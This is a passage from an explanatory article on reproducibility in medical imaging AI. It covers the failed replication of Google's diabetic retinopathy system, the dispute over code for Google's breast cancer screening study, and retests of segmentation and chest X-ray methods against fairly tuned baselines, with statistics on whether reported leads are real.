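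The list was still incomplete. In an earlier preprint, *Replication study*, Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2018) had to guess how Google's team had rescaled the brightness of the pixels, and tried three methods. The AUC on the Kaggle images was 0.86 with values from 0 to 1, 0.91 when they standardised each image by its own mean and spread, and 0.94 with values from −1 to 1. The 0 to 1 and −1 to 1 scales contain the same information, yet choosing between them changed the AUC by 0.08, twice the remaining gap to Google's result on EyePACS images. This is probably because the networks started from weights trained on everyday photographs scaled from −1 to 1.

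The preprint's AUC on Messidor-2 was 0.80, compared with 0.853 in the 2019 article. Both describe the same network, training method, learning rate, pixel scaling and stopping rule, so even the team's own descriptions do not explain the difference of about 0.05.

### How much of the gap each difference could explain

The two studies differed in at least seven ways.

| | Gulshan and colleagues | Voets and colleagues |
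|---|---|---|
| Images for training and tuning | 118,419 from the US and India | 57,146 from EyePACS |
| Grades per training image | 3 to 7 | 1 |
| Grades per test image | 7 or 8 | 1 |
| Messidor-2 grades | For each image | For each patient, from the worse eye |
| Macular oedema | Labelled | No labels for training |
| Ungradable images | Left out of the main test | About 20% of the Kaggle images, apparently kept in the test |
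| Hyperparameters | Tuned to their own data | Partly from the later list, partly by experiment |

The number of training images probably mattered little. Gulshan and colleagues retrained their system on smaller samples and found that performance levelled off at about 60,000 images. Voets and colleagues read the same graph as levelling off at about 40,000. They trained on about 45,700 images (80% of their 57,146), which is between the two estimates.

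The source of the images may have mattered more. Google's researchers told Voets's team privately that training on a single source can make a network depend on that source's cameras and patients, and that this had changed the AUC by as much as 0.10 in their experiments. The rebuilt system's AUC was 0.098 lower on the French images than on the Kaggle ones, so an effect that large would account for the whole drop. But the experiments were unpublished, and the drop could have other causes.

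The missing oedema labels can explain very little of the rebuilt system's weaker performance. When Gulshan and colleagues counted only moderate or worse retinopathy as disease, sensitivity on EyePACS-1 was 90.1% instead of 90.3%, and specificity was 98.2% instead of 98.1%. Google's researchers suggested that learning to predict oedema as well might have improved their network slightly. The public Messidor-2 grades also use a broader definition of oedema than Google's, which may have lowered the rebuilt system's results by a few more points.

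Image quality is also a weak explanation for the gap. Voets, who was not an ophthalmologist, judged the quality of the images himself, and removing the poor ones from training did not help. Poor images could have lowered the score on the Kaggle test set, but the gap was largest on Messidor-2, where Google's graders found only three ungradable images.

Having one grade per test image could have had a large effect. The calculation for ChestX-ray14 covered only findings that the labels had missed, but a single grader can err in both directions. Let a be the share of images labelled referable that are not, and b the share of images labelled non-referable that are. If the errors are unrelated to how severe the disease looks, a true AUC of A becomes

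measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5).

Gulshan and colleagues report that their ophthalmologists agreed, on average, on 77.7% of referable images in EyePACS-1 and 97.4% of the others. About 78 of every 1,000 images are referable. A typical single grader would mark 61 of those as referable, along with 24 of the 922 healthy or mild ones, so 24 of the 85 positive labels (28%) and about 2% of the negative labels would be wrong. Measured against such labels, even Google's system would see its area under the ROC curve fall from 0.991 to about 0.84.

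This overstates the effect, because graders disagree mostly about borderline images, which a network also scores in the middle. But the gap on the EyePACS images was only 0.04, and labels with a combined error of 8% would produce it.

Gulshan and colleagues had found that using one grade per image in their tuning set, instead of 4.5 on average, reduced specificity at 97% sensitivity by 36%. Voets and colleagues cite this figure as a possible explanation, but wrong labels lower this measure far more than they lower AUC. When some images labelled "referable" are really healthy, the threshold has to be very low to reach 97% sensitivity. In the same experiment, the number of grades per training image made no clear difference, although Voets and colleagues object that the networks had overfitted, which makes the result hard to interpret.

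Per-patient grades affect only Messidor-2. If one of a patient's eyes was referable, the photograph of the other eye apparently counted as referable too. Suppose a share h of the patients labelled referable had only one referable eye. Then h/2 of the positive labels are wrong, and a true AUC of 0.99 becomes 0.99 − 0.49·h/2. If h is one third, the AUC falls to 0.91. To explain the entire drop to 0.853, h would have to be at least 56%, so these grades are unlikely to be the only cause.

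Label errors could therefore explain the whole gap on the Kaggle images, and label errors together with the single source of training images could explain the gap on Messidor-2. Nobody can say how much each factor contributed, because they all changed at once. According to the preprint, if a method is carefully repeated on the original data and gives different numbers, this suggests that the description of the method is incomplete. Without the original data, there is no way to tell whether the difference comes from a poor description or from different images.

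Two further tests would better separate the causes. Voets's program is public, so researchers could score it on Messidor-2 against several experts' grades for each image. Google could also score its own system against the public grades for each patient. If the AUC of Google's system also fell to about 0.85, the labels would be the main cause.

Voets and colleagues said that the original study or their own might contain an error, but they did not think their result invalidated the original finding. They pointed out that other teams had also built networks that detect diabetic retinopathy, and that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised one of these, IDx-DR, in 2018. This is good evidence that the task is feasible, but weaker evidence that 0.99 is the right number for Google's system, since the other teams tested different systems on different images.

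### The breast cancer study and its missing settings

In January 2020, McKinney and colleagues reported in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* that their system could surpass human experts at predicting breast cancer from mammograms (breast X-rays). It reduced false positives by 5.7 percentage points in the United States and 1.2 in Britain. The British test used images of almost 26,000 women from OPTIMAM, a British research database, according to AuntMinnie's *AI performs well in large-scale breast screening study* (2020).

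McKinney's team did not release the code, explaining that it depended heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware, but said that the written description was detailed enough for others to replicate the work. Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, disagreed. The system combined three models, which examined single lesions, whole breasts and whole cases, and they listed what the paper disclosed about training each one:

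| Model | Learning rate | Change in learning rate over time | Training method | Momentum | Images per batch | Epochs (passes through the data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Missing | Missing | Gradient descent with momentum | Missing | 4 | Missing |
| Breast | 0.0001 | Given | Adam | Does not apply | Unclear | 120,000 |
| Case | Missing | Missing | Missing | Does not apply | 2 | Missing |

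Eight of the 18 entries are missing and one is unclear. More may be missing, because nobody can rule out momentum for the case model without knowing how the team trained it. The 120,000 is presumably the number of training steps, because 120,000 passes through a large collection of mammograms would be implausible.

Haibe-Kains and colleagues also noted that the breast cancer paper left out the settings for data augmentation, the random changes that researchers make to training images to add variety. In the eye disease system, a single undocumented choice about pixel values changed the AUC by 0.08, which suggests that such omissions can affect results.

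They accepted that hospitals cannot always publish patients' images, but argued that privacy is no reason to withhold code. Even if Google's internal tools made the code impossible to run elsewhere, they argued, the team could have published it for others to read, with a small artificial dataset to show how it worked. For the patient data, they proposed releasing the system's prediction and the correct label for each case, or letting a few independent experts inspect the data under supervision. Without such access, they wrote, the paper amounted to the "promotion of a closed technology".

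### Google's reply and the argument over sharing

McKinney and six Google colleagues published a reply alongside the criticism. They thanked the critics for noticing the missing hyperparameters and published an addendum to the original paper with those hyperparameters and more detail on augmentation. They refused to release the remaining code or the trained model.

Google's team pointed out that any researcher can apply for access to the patient data in OPTIMAM, which Google had helped to fund, and that another group had already published results from it. The American images belonged to a hospital system that had shared them with Google under an ethics board's approval, so Google had no right to pass them on. Small public collections of mammograms exist, but the team thought that limiting research to them would give a very narrow picture of how a system works in practice.

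The Google researchers replied that most of the system's code came from software Google had already made public. The rest mainly loaded data and distributed the training across Google's computers, and they thought it had little scientific value to outsiders.

This is the weakest part of the reply. Code that loads data can also determine which images go into training and how the program alters them, and many of the errors in medical imaging occur in these steps. In Hon and Khan's Alzheimer's study, for example, confirming the suspected leak required the code. There is no sign of such an error in the breast cancer study, but outsiders can't check this for themselves.

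The case against releasing the trained model is stronger. Regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device, and a hospital might use a freely available copy on patients before regulators had approved it. The reply also cites evidence that attackers can sometimes extract information about the training data from a model's parameters. Haibe-Kains and colleagues had anticipated this objection and suggested differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person. Google's team answered that researchers were still studying how to protect models from such attacks. They also argued that medical technology has to remain commercially sustainable. That gives a company a reason to keep its model secret, but it doesn't make the published result easier to check.

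Google's team did not respond to the proposal to publish predictions and labels. A file with one line per woman would let others recalculate the scores, try different thresholds and check whether the system did worse for particular groups, without access to the images or the model. It would not reveal leakage or a faulty split, and some privacy risk would remain if it included details such as age or hospital.

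After the exchange, an outside team had the missing settings, some of the underlying software and a way to apply for the British images. It still lacked the American images, the rest of the code and the trained model, so it could try to reimplement the system using the British images but could not rerun the original experiment.

### What later tests on British women found

In 2026, a partnership of Google, universities and British hospitals published two large studies of a newer version of the system. Google employees co-wrote both, and Christopher Kelly, first author of one, had co-signed the 2020 reply. The studies test the claim on new patients, but they are not independent reproductions, and they cannot confirm the exact scores from 2020 because the researchers had changed the system's design.

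*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's system on old mammograms of 115,973 women from five screening services, replacing any women whose images Google had already used to train or test it. The researchers compared the system with the first of the two people who normally read each mammogram in Britain. They counted every cancer found within 39 months, including those that nobody had noticed at the time.

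The system found 54.1% of these cancers and the first reader 43.7%, a gain of 1.8 cancers per 1,000 women. Its specificity was lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%, which meant about 9 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, whereas the 2020 paper had reported fewer false positives. The team had chosen a sensitive threshold, and a later analysis suggested that a stricter one could match the readers' specificity while finding a competitive number of cancers. Among women attending for the first time, the system recalled fewer than the reader did (7.1% against 11.8%) and found slightly more cancers.

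Kelly and colleagues describe the lower specificity as "noninferior" because they had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 5 percentage points. That margin would have allowed false alarms to roughly double, from 48 to about 98 per 1,000 healthy women.

The team then connected the system to 12 screening sites in London for about two months, without showing its results to the doctors. At the threshold chosen from older images, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, compared with 4.7% for the readers at both services. The team had aimed to keep the system's rate within 2 percentage points of the readers' rate, but achieved this only at the first service.

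The system's AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 in this live test, the same as on the old images. AUC does not depend on the threshold, so it stayed high even though the system would at first have recalled more than twice as many women as the readers. The images used to set the threshold were about eight years old, and hospitals had since bought new scanners. In the data from 2016, a newer scanner from the same manufacturer had already raised the system's recall rate from 6.3% to 10.9%. The live test included only 73 cancers, too few to estimate sensitivity precisely.

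The second study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens when doctors see the system's answers. It used old mammograms of 45,602 women and replaced the second reader with the system. Where the rules required arbitration, pairs of experienced readers then made the final decision.

Before arbitration, the human reader and the system together flagged 32% of the interval cancers, which cause symptoms between two screening visits, while two human readers flagged 15%. Arbitration reduced these figures to 8.8% and 5.9%. The arbitrators overruled 93 of the system's alarms for women who did have cancer, mostly cancers that nobody had found at the original visit. They often had good reason to disagree, because the system had marked the wrong spot in about half of the cases that the team could check.

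Overall, sensitivity was 49.2% with the system and 48.0% without it, and specificity was 96.8% with it and 96.5% without it. The system's main benefit was to reduce reading time, which Warren and colleagues estimate would fall by 36% to 44%. This is a good result for a health service that is short of radiologists, but much more modest than surpassing experts, and the study found no clear evidence that the combined process detects cancer earlier.

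Neither study tested the system on American women, for whom the 2020 paper had reported the larger improvement. In Google's summary, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) write that more work is needed to prove the system is effective in actual screening. HospiMedica's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload* reports that a British trial called EDITH will compare several AI tools at 30 sites.

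### Two brain tumour methods chosen for good reporting

Google's two papers left out settings needed to rebuild their models. In *Deep learning for automatic brain tumour segmentation on MRI*, Gryska, Björkman-Burtscher and colleagues (2022) tested whether well-reported methods can be reproduced. They chose two methods for outlining brain tumours, both described in papers that met established criteria for reproducibility, then rebuilt them from the published information and repeated the original tests.

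They reproduced the results of one method but not the other, whose description did not explain the pre-processing well enough for them to rebuild it. For brain MRI, pre-processing typically includes aligning a patient's different scans, removing the skull from the images and putting brightness on a common scale. A network trained on images prepared one way may fail on images prepared another way, even if the network itself is an exact copy.

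The team also tested the method they had managed to rebuild on patients from their own hospital. The mean Dice score was 0.77 for high-grade gliomas, 0.73 for low-grade gliomas and 0.61 for meningiomas, which grow from the membranes around the brain. Pre-processing caused problems even for this method, and errors at that stage lowered some of these scores. The meningioma result counts against the original paper only if that paper claimed to cover meningiomas.

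Two attempts, one of them successful, are too few to estimate how often well-reported methods can be reproduced, because a 95% interval for the rate runs from about 1% to 99%. The failed attempt does show that a paper can satisfy a checklist and still leave out something essential. In her doctoral thesis, *Automatic tumour segmentation in brain images* (2022), Gryska reports that this failure led the team to propose adding pre-processing to a commonly used checklist.

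*Reproducibility of deep learning in digital pathology whole slide image analysis* describes attempts to rebuild several methods for analysing tissue slides, all of which used the same public datasets. Here too, the preparation of the data was harder to reproduce than later steps, such as classifying small patches of a slide. Papers were often unclear about how the researchers had split the dataset, how they had cut out the patches and which part of the data their scores covered.

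### When a failed reproduction counts against a result

How much a failure should lower confidence in a result depends on how likely the failure would have been if the result were correct:

odds that the result is wrong, after the failure = odds before × P(failure if wrong) / P(failure if correct).

A failed reproduction is much stronger evidence against a published score when the team has the original code, data and settings, as an example with invented percentages shows. Suppose someone initially sees a 10% chance that a score is wrong, which is odds of 1 to 9. A team that rebuilds the method with other images and guessed settings might fail 95% of the time if the score is wrong, but also 70% of the time if it is correct. Failure then multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.70 = 1.36, which raises the chance that the score is wrong to only 13%. With the original code, data and settings, the team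 might fail only 5% of the time if the score is correct. Failure would then multiply the odds by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 and raise the chance to 68%.

Voets's attempt to reproduce the eye disease system gives some reason to doubt that others could get 0.99 with public data, but little reason to think that Google measured its own system incorrectly. Haibe-Kains and colleagues made no new measurements in their criticism of the breast cancer study. They argued that outsiders could not check the result, and they would have been right about the missing information even if every number in the paper was correct.

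A result that nobody can check does not become more credible because nobody has refuted it. The study of the two brain tumour methods could not test the second method's original scores because the team never managed to build the system that had produced them.

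## Claims to beat earlier methods, retested on equal terms

Few papers in medical imaging try to reproduce an earlier result. Most present a new method, with a table in which it scores higher than several older methods, called baselines. The size of its lead depends on how well the researchers ran the baselines.

A weak baseline, meaning a comparison method that performs worse than it could, can arise without bad intent. A team may tune its own network for months, then copy a competing method's score from an old paper or run that method's code once with default settings. The team credits the whole difference to its new idea, although part of the difference would disappear if the competing method had been tuned as carefully.

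Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *nnU-Net Revisited*, list other advantages unrelated to the new idea. Researchers may train the new method on extra data, start it from a pretrained network while the methods it is compared with start from random values, give it more computing power, or average the outputs of 20 networks. Any of these can decide a comparison. When Isensee and colleagues pretrained a network called STU-Net on a separate dataset, its Dice score on CT scans of kidney tumours rose from 0.858 to 0.883 without any change to its design. On brain tumour scans, however, the same pretrained network failed to learn with the default learning rate.

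### nnU-Net against newer segmentation networks

Most papers that introduce a new network for outlining organs and tumours claim that it beats U-Net, a convolutional network from 2015. A convolutional network calculates each feature from a small neighbourhood of the image. U-Net shrinks the image to recognise large structures, then enlarges it and adds back the fine detail needed for precise outlines. In 2018, Isensee's group released nnU-Net, a program that configures a U-Net automatically for each dataset. For example, it sets the method for resampling scans and the size of the piece processed at once. The group argued that careful configuration matters more than a new architecture (the arrangement of a network's layers).

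Researchers have since borrowed two newer architectures from other fields. Transformers compare distant parts of an image with one another, and Mamba networks read the image as a sequence, which takes less computation when the sequence is long. Papers on both reported higher scores than U-Net's.

Isensee and colleagues retrained 19 systems on six public datasets: BTCV (30 scans of abdominal organs), ACDC (200 heart scans), LiTS (131 liver tumour scans), BraTS (1,251 brain tumour scans), KiTS (489 kidney tumour scans) and AMOS (360 scans of abdominal organs). Every system had to fit on one graphics processor with 40 GB of memory, and all used the same five-fold cross-validation splits. If a system could configure itself, the team let it. Otherwise they used its developers' settings for the most similar dataset, or the defaults, and lowered the learning rate if training failed. The table shows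 Dice scores for some of the systems, averaged over the structures in each dataset, and the hours per training run.

| System | Type | BTCV | ACDC | LiTS | BraTS | KiTS | AMOS | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net, original | Convolutional | 0.831 | 0.915 | 0.801 | 0.912 | 0.860 | 0.886 | 9 |
| nnU-Net, larger version (ResEnc L) | Convolutional | 0.834 | 0.917 | 0.816 | 0.911 | 0.882 | 0.894 | 35 |
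| MedNeXt, smaller kernel | Convolutional | 0.847 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.914 | 0.883 | 0.896 | 68 |
| SwinUNETR | Transformer | 0.789 | 0.913 | 0.765 | 0.907 | 0.813 | 0.838 | 15 |
| SwinUNETR-V2 | Transformer | 0.809 | 0.920 | 0.779 | 0.907 | 0.841 | 0.862 | 15 |
| nnFormer | Transformer | 0.809 | 0.924 | 0.774 | 0.902 | 0.759 | 0.816 | 8 |
| CoTr | Transformer | 0.820 | 0.906 | 0.791 | 0.907 | 0.846 | 0.880 | 18 |
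| U-Mamba, bottleneck version | Mamba | 0.835 | 0.918 | 0.804 | 0.913 | 0.862 | 0.891 | 24 |
| U-Mamba with its Mamba layers off | Convolutional | 0.837 | 0.919 | 0.806 | 0.913 | 0.860 | 0.890 | 24 |

The four Transformer networks beat the original nnU-Net in only two of 24 comparisons, both on ACDC. On KiTS, nnFormer was 0.102 behind.

In this experiment, the Mamba layers did not cause U-Mamba's small lead over the original nnU-Net. The version in the table scores slightly higher on all six datasets, which is consistent with its developers' claim. But it also has residual connections, shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer, and the original nnU-Net lacks these. Isensee and colleagues therefore ran a control missing from the U-Mamba paper, switching off the Mamba layers and keeping everything else. The average over the six datasets was 0.8707 without Mamba and 0.8705 with it.

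MedNeXt's claim held up in the retest. It scored 0.001 to 0.022 higher than the original nnU-Net on every dataset, although training took more than seven times as long. Part of its lead over the larger nnU-Net came from resampling scans to one-millimetre cubic voxels, whereas nnU-Net had used much thicker slices for ACDC. With the same voxels as MedNeXt, the larger nnU-Net's score on ACDC rose from 0.917 to 0.926, almost exactly MedNeXt's result. On BTCV, the same change closed about half of the gap.

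Isensee's group had a stake in the results because it had created nnU-Net, and several people on the retest had also worked on MedNeXt. Most of the other systems ran on default settings or settings meant for a similar dataset. This made a large difference for Auto3DSeg, a rival program that also configures networks automatically and had won the 2023 KiTS competition. Its best network scored 0.811 on KiTS in the main comparison. When the team followed an official Auto3DSeg tutorial on one of the five folds, using eight processors and about 247 processor hours, the score on that fold rose from 0.837 to 0.878. The new score was higher than the original nnU-Net's (0.863 after 9 hours) and almost equal to that of a modestly enlarged nnU-Net (0.879 after 11 hours). The retest supports the conclusion that nnU-Net works better without extra tuning and takes less computing time, but it doesn't show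 that Auto3DSeg produces worse networks when experts run it.

The comparison also shows how much configuration can matter. SwinUNETR scored 0.813 on KiTS inside nnU-Net but 0.528 inside Auto3DSeg, even though the Auto3DSeg version started from pretrained weights. That difference of 0.285 is larger than any difference between architectures in the table.

Isensee and colleagues also examined which datasets are useful for comparing methods. They divided the spread of scores between methods by the spread of one method's scores across the five folds. The ratio was 4.7 for AMOS, 4.4 for KiTS and 3.6 for ACDC, but only 0.9 for BTCV, and they recommend the first three for comparisons. The recommendation of ACDC depends on Auto3DSeg, two of whose networks scored very badly there. Without Auto3DSeg, ACDC's ratio falls to 1.0. The measure is also stricter than necessary, because some of the spread across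 folds comes from differences in how hard the patients are, and much of this variation cancels when two methods are compared on the same folds, as they were here. Still, small leads on BTCV are weak evidence, and several papers that claimed a better architecture had relied on BTCV or BraTS for at least half of their datasets. Papers making such claims used a median of three datasets.

### Other retests of segmentation networks

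Mohammadi Kazaj, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *From Claims to Evidence*, repeated the comparison at other institutions, with other datasets and 2D slices instead of whole scans. The networks scored similarly on simple tasks such as heart MRI, where all 15 scored between 0.89 and 0.92. On abdominal CT with 13 organs, nnU-Net scored 0.78, two Transformer networks scored 0.47 and 0.60, and the team's own Mamba-based network scored 0.80. On most datasets, however, the team's network did not differ significantly from nnU-Net, and Mamba-based networks took roughly 5 to 20 times as long to train. The team trained each network only once, for 250 rounds, which may have been too few for networks that learn slowly.

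*U-Bench* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison, testing 100 variants of U-Net on 28 datasets of 2D images. More than 80% of the variants showed no statistically significant improvement over the plain U-Net on test images from the dataset they were trained on. Over a decade, the best variant of each year gained only 1 to 2 percentage points on average in intersection over union. Of the 100 papers that introduced the variants, 73 had not tested their gains for statistical significance.

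But the newer designs did better on external tests, where the gains averaged more than 3 points across eight other datasets and more of them were significant. The usual benchmark, with training and test images from one source, may therefore miss an advantage that would matter to a hospital. Only 16 of the 100 papers included an external test. A non-significant result also doesn't prove that two networks are equally good, particularly on a small test set.

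Some of the *nnU-Net Revisited* researchers later re-examined Transformers in *Primus* (Wald, Roy and colleagues, 2025). They trained nine well-known Transformer networks and an nnU-Net under identical conditions. All nine scored lower than nnU-Net on KiTS, and eight scored lower on a set of abdominal organs. The team then removed the Transformer blocks and retrained what was left. In six of the nine networks the Dice score fell by less than 3 points, and in four of those six it rose in some tests. Most of these networks contain a large convolutional part, which apparently accounted for their performance. The networks that did depend on their Transformer blocks were among the weakest.

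They then designed a network that relies mainly on its Transformer. Over nine datasets, the medium-sized PrimusV2 averaged 0.814, against 0.807 for the default nnU-Net, 0.815 for a larger nnU-Net and 0.817 for MedNeXt. So the failure of the earlier Transformers was not inherent to the architecture.

The team developed PrimusV2 on four of those datasets and left the other five untouched until the end. It leads the default nnU-Net by an average of 0.016 on the first four, but the two are level at 0.763 on the other five. Larger networks may have more of an advantage on the first four, since the larger nnU-Net and MedNeXt also gain much more there. This is a simpler explanation than PrimusV2 being fitted to its development data. PrimusV2 has almost five times as many parameters as the default nnU-Net, so the default is a somewhat weak baseline here too, and the larger nnU-Net is the fairer one.

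Other groups may not get the same results. *Beyond scalar losses* (2026), a paper on making networks' stated confidence more accurate, also trained Primus on KiTS. It reports Dice scores of 0.669 and 0.676 and calls the overall performance poor. Its purpose was not to compare architectures, so its Primus runs may have used less suitable settings, which is how weak baselines arise.

### BenchX and the revival of an old method

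Chest X-ray research has a similar problem. In vision-language pretraining, a network learns from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. Researchers then fine-tune it for a particular task with a smaller number of labelled images. ConVIRT, one of the first methods of this kind, learns to match each X-ray with its report. Later papers, including GLoRIA's, used ConVIRT as a baseline.

Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *BenchX*, compared ConVIRT with eight later methods. (A *BenchX* from 2026 is an unrelated benchmark for cancer detection.) The original papers had pretrained on different data. Some used only frontal X-rays, others included side views, and some added whole datasets. Zhou and colleagues pretrained every method except MedCLIP on the frontal X-rays in the official training split of MIMIC-CXR. MedCLIP needs sentence labels that its developers had not released, so the team used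 the already pretrained network.

They also gave all methods the same image sizes and the same data splits for each task. For segmentation, they attached the same standard network, UperNet, to every pretrained image encoder and trained only UperNet. Earlier papers had often used U-Net, which does not fit Transformer encoders, so nobody could tell whether a better score came from the pretraining or from the segmentation network. For writing reports, they also used one standard generator. They repeated each experiment with three seeds.

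For classification, Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of fine-tuning and looked for the best one for each method, rather than using identical settings for all. The options included a separate learning rate for the newly added final layer, normalised image features and different starting weights. The table shows the AUC on ChestX-ray14 after fine-tuning the networks on only 1% of the training images.

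| Method | Simple fine-tuning | Best of four settings | Rank, simple | Rank, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRM | 0.779 | 0.801 | 1 | 1 |
| MGCA, Transformer version | 0.777 | 0.782 | 2 | 2 |
| REFERS | 0.768 | 0.768 | 3 | 4 |
| MedCLIP, Transformer version | 0.755 | 0.759 | 4 | 5 |
| MedKLIP | 0.744 | 0.752 | 5 | 6 |
| MedCLIP, convolutional version | 0.741 | 0.742 | 6 | 8 |
| GLoRIA | 0.728 | 0.749 | 7= | 7 |
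| MGCA, convolutional version | 0.728 | 0.738 | 7= | 9 |
| ConVIRT | 0.717 | 0.770 | 9 | 3 |

ConVIRT rose from last place to third, and nearly all of its gain came from the separate learning rate. A team that tuned GLoRIA well and ran ConVIRT with simple fine-tuning would report that GLoRIA led by 0.032. If the team tuned both well, ConVIRT would lead by 0.021.

No single setting was best for every method. The combination that worked best for ConVIRT lowered the AUC of MedCLIP's Transformer version from 0.755 to 0.707. Identical settings can therefore be unfair, because they favour the methods they suit. Tuning every method with the same effort is fairer but takes more work. Picking the best of four scores also slightly inflates each method's result if the choice depends on the test images, but that could hardly produce a gain of 0.053.

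ConVIRT did well on only some tasks. Of ten networks, it ranked third on multi-label classification, seventh on segmentation and ninth on report writing. Its average rank over four groups of tasks placed it eighth. MRM and the Transformer version of MGCA were clearly the best overall. Zhou and colleagues conclude that newer methods generally outperform ConVIRT and GLoRIA, but by less than the original papers reported.

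Zhou and colleagues mislabel the results in their summary. They say the results come from networks fine-tuned on all the training images, but the printed multi-label averages match the mean of the results with 1%, 10% and 100% of the images. This matters because the methods differ much less when labels are plentiful: with all the training images, the AUCs on ChestX-ray14 range only from 0.835 to 0.853. They also acknowledge that they may not have found the best settings for every method, so their table may still contain weak baselines.

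### How likely it is that the winner is no better

Even a fair comparison can rank the wrong method first, because the test set is only a sample of patients. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers on classification or segmentation from the 2023 conference of MICCAI, a leading society for medical image computing. More than 80% printed the best method's scores in bold to show that it beat the others. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the difference was statistically significant. The median lead over the second-best method was 0.01 in both accuracy and Dice score.

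The team estimated the probability that the second-ranked method is in truth at least as good as the first. For classification, the cases on which both methods are right or both are wrong tell us nothing about which is better. Only the disagreements count. Let a be the number of cases that only method A gets right and b the number that only B gets right. If all possible true accuracies seemed equally plausible before the test, A's true share of the disagreements follows a beta distribution with parameters a + 1 and b + 1, and B is at least as good if that share is one half or less. Christodoulou and colleagues calculated the probability by random sampling, but for whole numbers it has an exact form:

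P(B is at least as good) = P(at least a + 1 heads in a + b + 1 tosses of a fair coin).

Suppose methods A and B are tested on the same 100 cases. A gets 81 right, B gets 80, and both are right on 67, so A alone is right on 14 cases and B alone on 13. If each of these 27 disagreements were equally likely to favor either method, A would win at least 14 of them 50% of the time. A's one-point lead is therefore very weak evidence that it is the better method.

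Papers rarely report how many cases both methods got right. That number affects the probability, but no possible value would support this claim. If A and B disagree as much as their totals allow, both are right on 61 cases and the probability is 44%. If they disagree as little as possible, A is right on all 80 cases that B gets right plus one more, and the probability is still 25%.

For segmentation, each case has a Dice score, so the method compares average scores:

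P(B is at least as good) = T[√n · (mean of B − mean of A) / √(s_A² + s_B² − 2·r·s_A·s_B)].

Here n is the number of test cases, s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores across cases, and r is the correlation between their scores. T gives the probability that a t-distributed variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom falls below the value in brackets. A high correlation makes small leads more credible, because both methods then tend to score low on the same cases. With 100 cases, a lead of 0.01, standard deviations of 0.10 and a correlation of 0.67, the probability is about 11%. Doubling the standard deviations to 0.20 raises it to about 27%.

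### What the estimate has to assume

Christodoulou and colleagues could apply these formulas to only 43 classification and 131 segmentation papers, because the others lacked a separate test set or didn't report its size or suitable scores. Even these papers seldom reported everything the formulas need, so the team estimated missing standard deviations from the mean scores, using a relationship they had worked out earlier. The correlation of 0.67 came from 19 methods that had competed on ten segmentation tasks. For classification, the team trained five networks on 12 tasks and found that two networks were typically both right on 67% of the cases, which is a different measure that happens to have the same value.

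With these assumptions, the probability that the winner was no better exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. It exceeded 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. The results hardly changed when the team assumed higher or lower values.

The 86% figure means that most papers had too little evidence for what they claimed, not that 86% of the claims are false. A claim with a 10% probability of being false counts towards the 86%, although it is probably true. The probability also can't exceed 50%, its value when two methods have equal scores.

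The assumption about agreement makes the classification figure somewhat too high. Two methods with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.94 must both be right on at least 89% of cases, so the assumed 67% is impossible. Christodoulou and colleagues then used the nearest possible value, 89%, which implies that the two methods never fail on the same image. In practice, both tend to fail on hard images. With 500 test images, their rule gives a probability of 25%, but if the methods share 20 of their errors, it is 11%. That is still above 5%, but the estimate can be off by a factor of two for accurate methods. Trying higher values of agreement does not reveal this problem unless they exceed 89%.

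Other simplifications make the estimate too low. The formulas don't account for leakage, tuning on the test images or weak baselines. A huge test set would make it almost certain that a well-tuned GLoRIA beats a badly tuned ConVIRT, but the conclusion about the two methods would still be wrong.

The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation. In simulations by Christodoulou and colleagues, bringing the probability below 5% for a lead of 0.01 required at least eight times as many images for classification and ten times as many for segmentation. The number of images needed depends on how often the methods disagree. With the accuracies and agreement in the 100-case example, it would take about 7,300 cases.

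A confidence interval around each score would at least show readers how uncertain it is. None of the classification papers and only five of the segmentation papers reported a standard deviation measured on an independent test set. Intervals can also mislead if they are calculated from too few cases. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026), a study by many of the same researchers, checked how often several standard kinds of interval contain the true score, using 24 imaging tasks. The number of cases needed for a reliable interval ranged from a few dozen to several thousand, depending on the task, the measure and the averaging method.

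### Retraining the same method

Larger test sets don't remove the randomness of training. Zech had shown this randomness for chest X-rays by retraining CheXNet 50 times, and Bosma, Peeters and colleagues measured how it affects significance tests in *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2023). They trained published systems for five tasks seven or ten times each on the same data. Each system averages 5 or 20 networks, which should already smooth out much of the chance variation.

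| Task | Trainings | Measure | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer on MRI | 7 | AUC | 0.023 |
| Pancreatic cancer on CT | 7 | AUC | 0.038 |
| Cancer risk of lung nodules on CT | 10 | AUC | 0.017 |
| Outlining the prostate on MRI | 7 | Dice | 0.019 |
| Outlining the pancreas on CT | 7 | Dice | 0.002 |

For prostate cancer, the AUC had a standard deviation of 0.008 between trainings. If the variation is normally distributed, two trainings of the same method will differ by more than 0.01 over a third of the time. Researchers who train the old and new methods only once each could easily report such a difference as progress.

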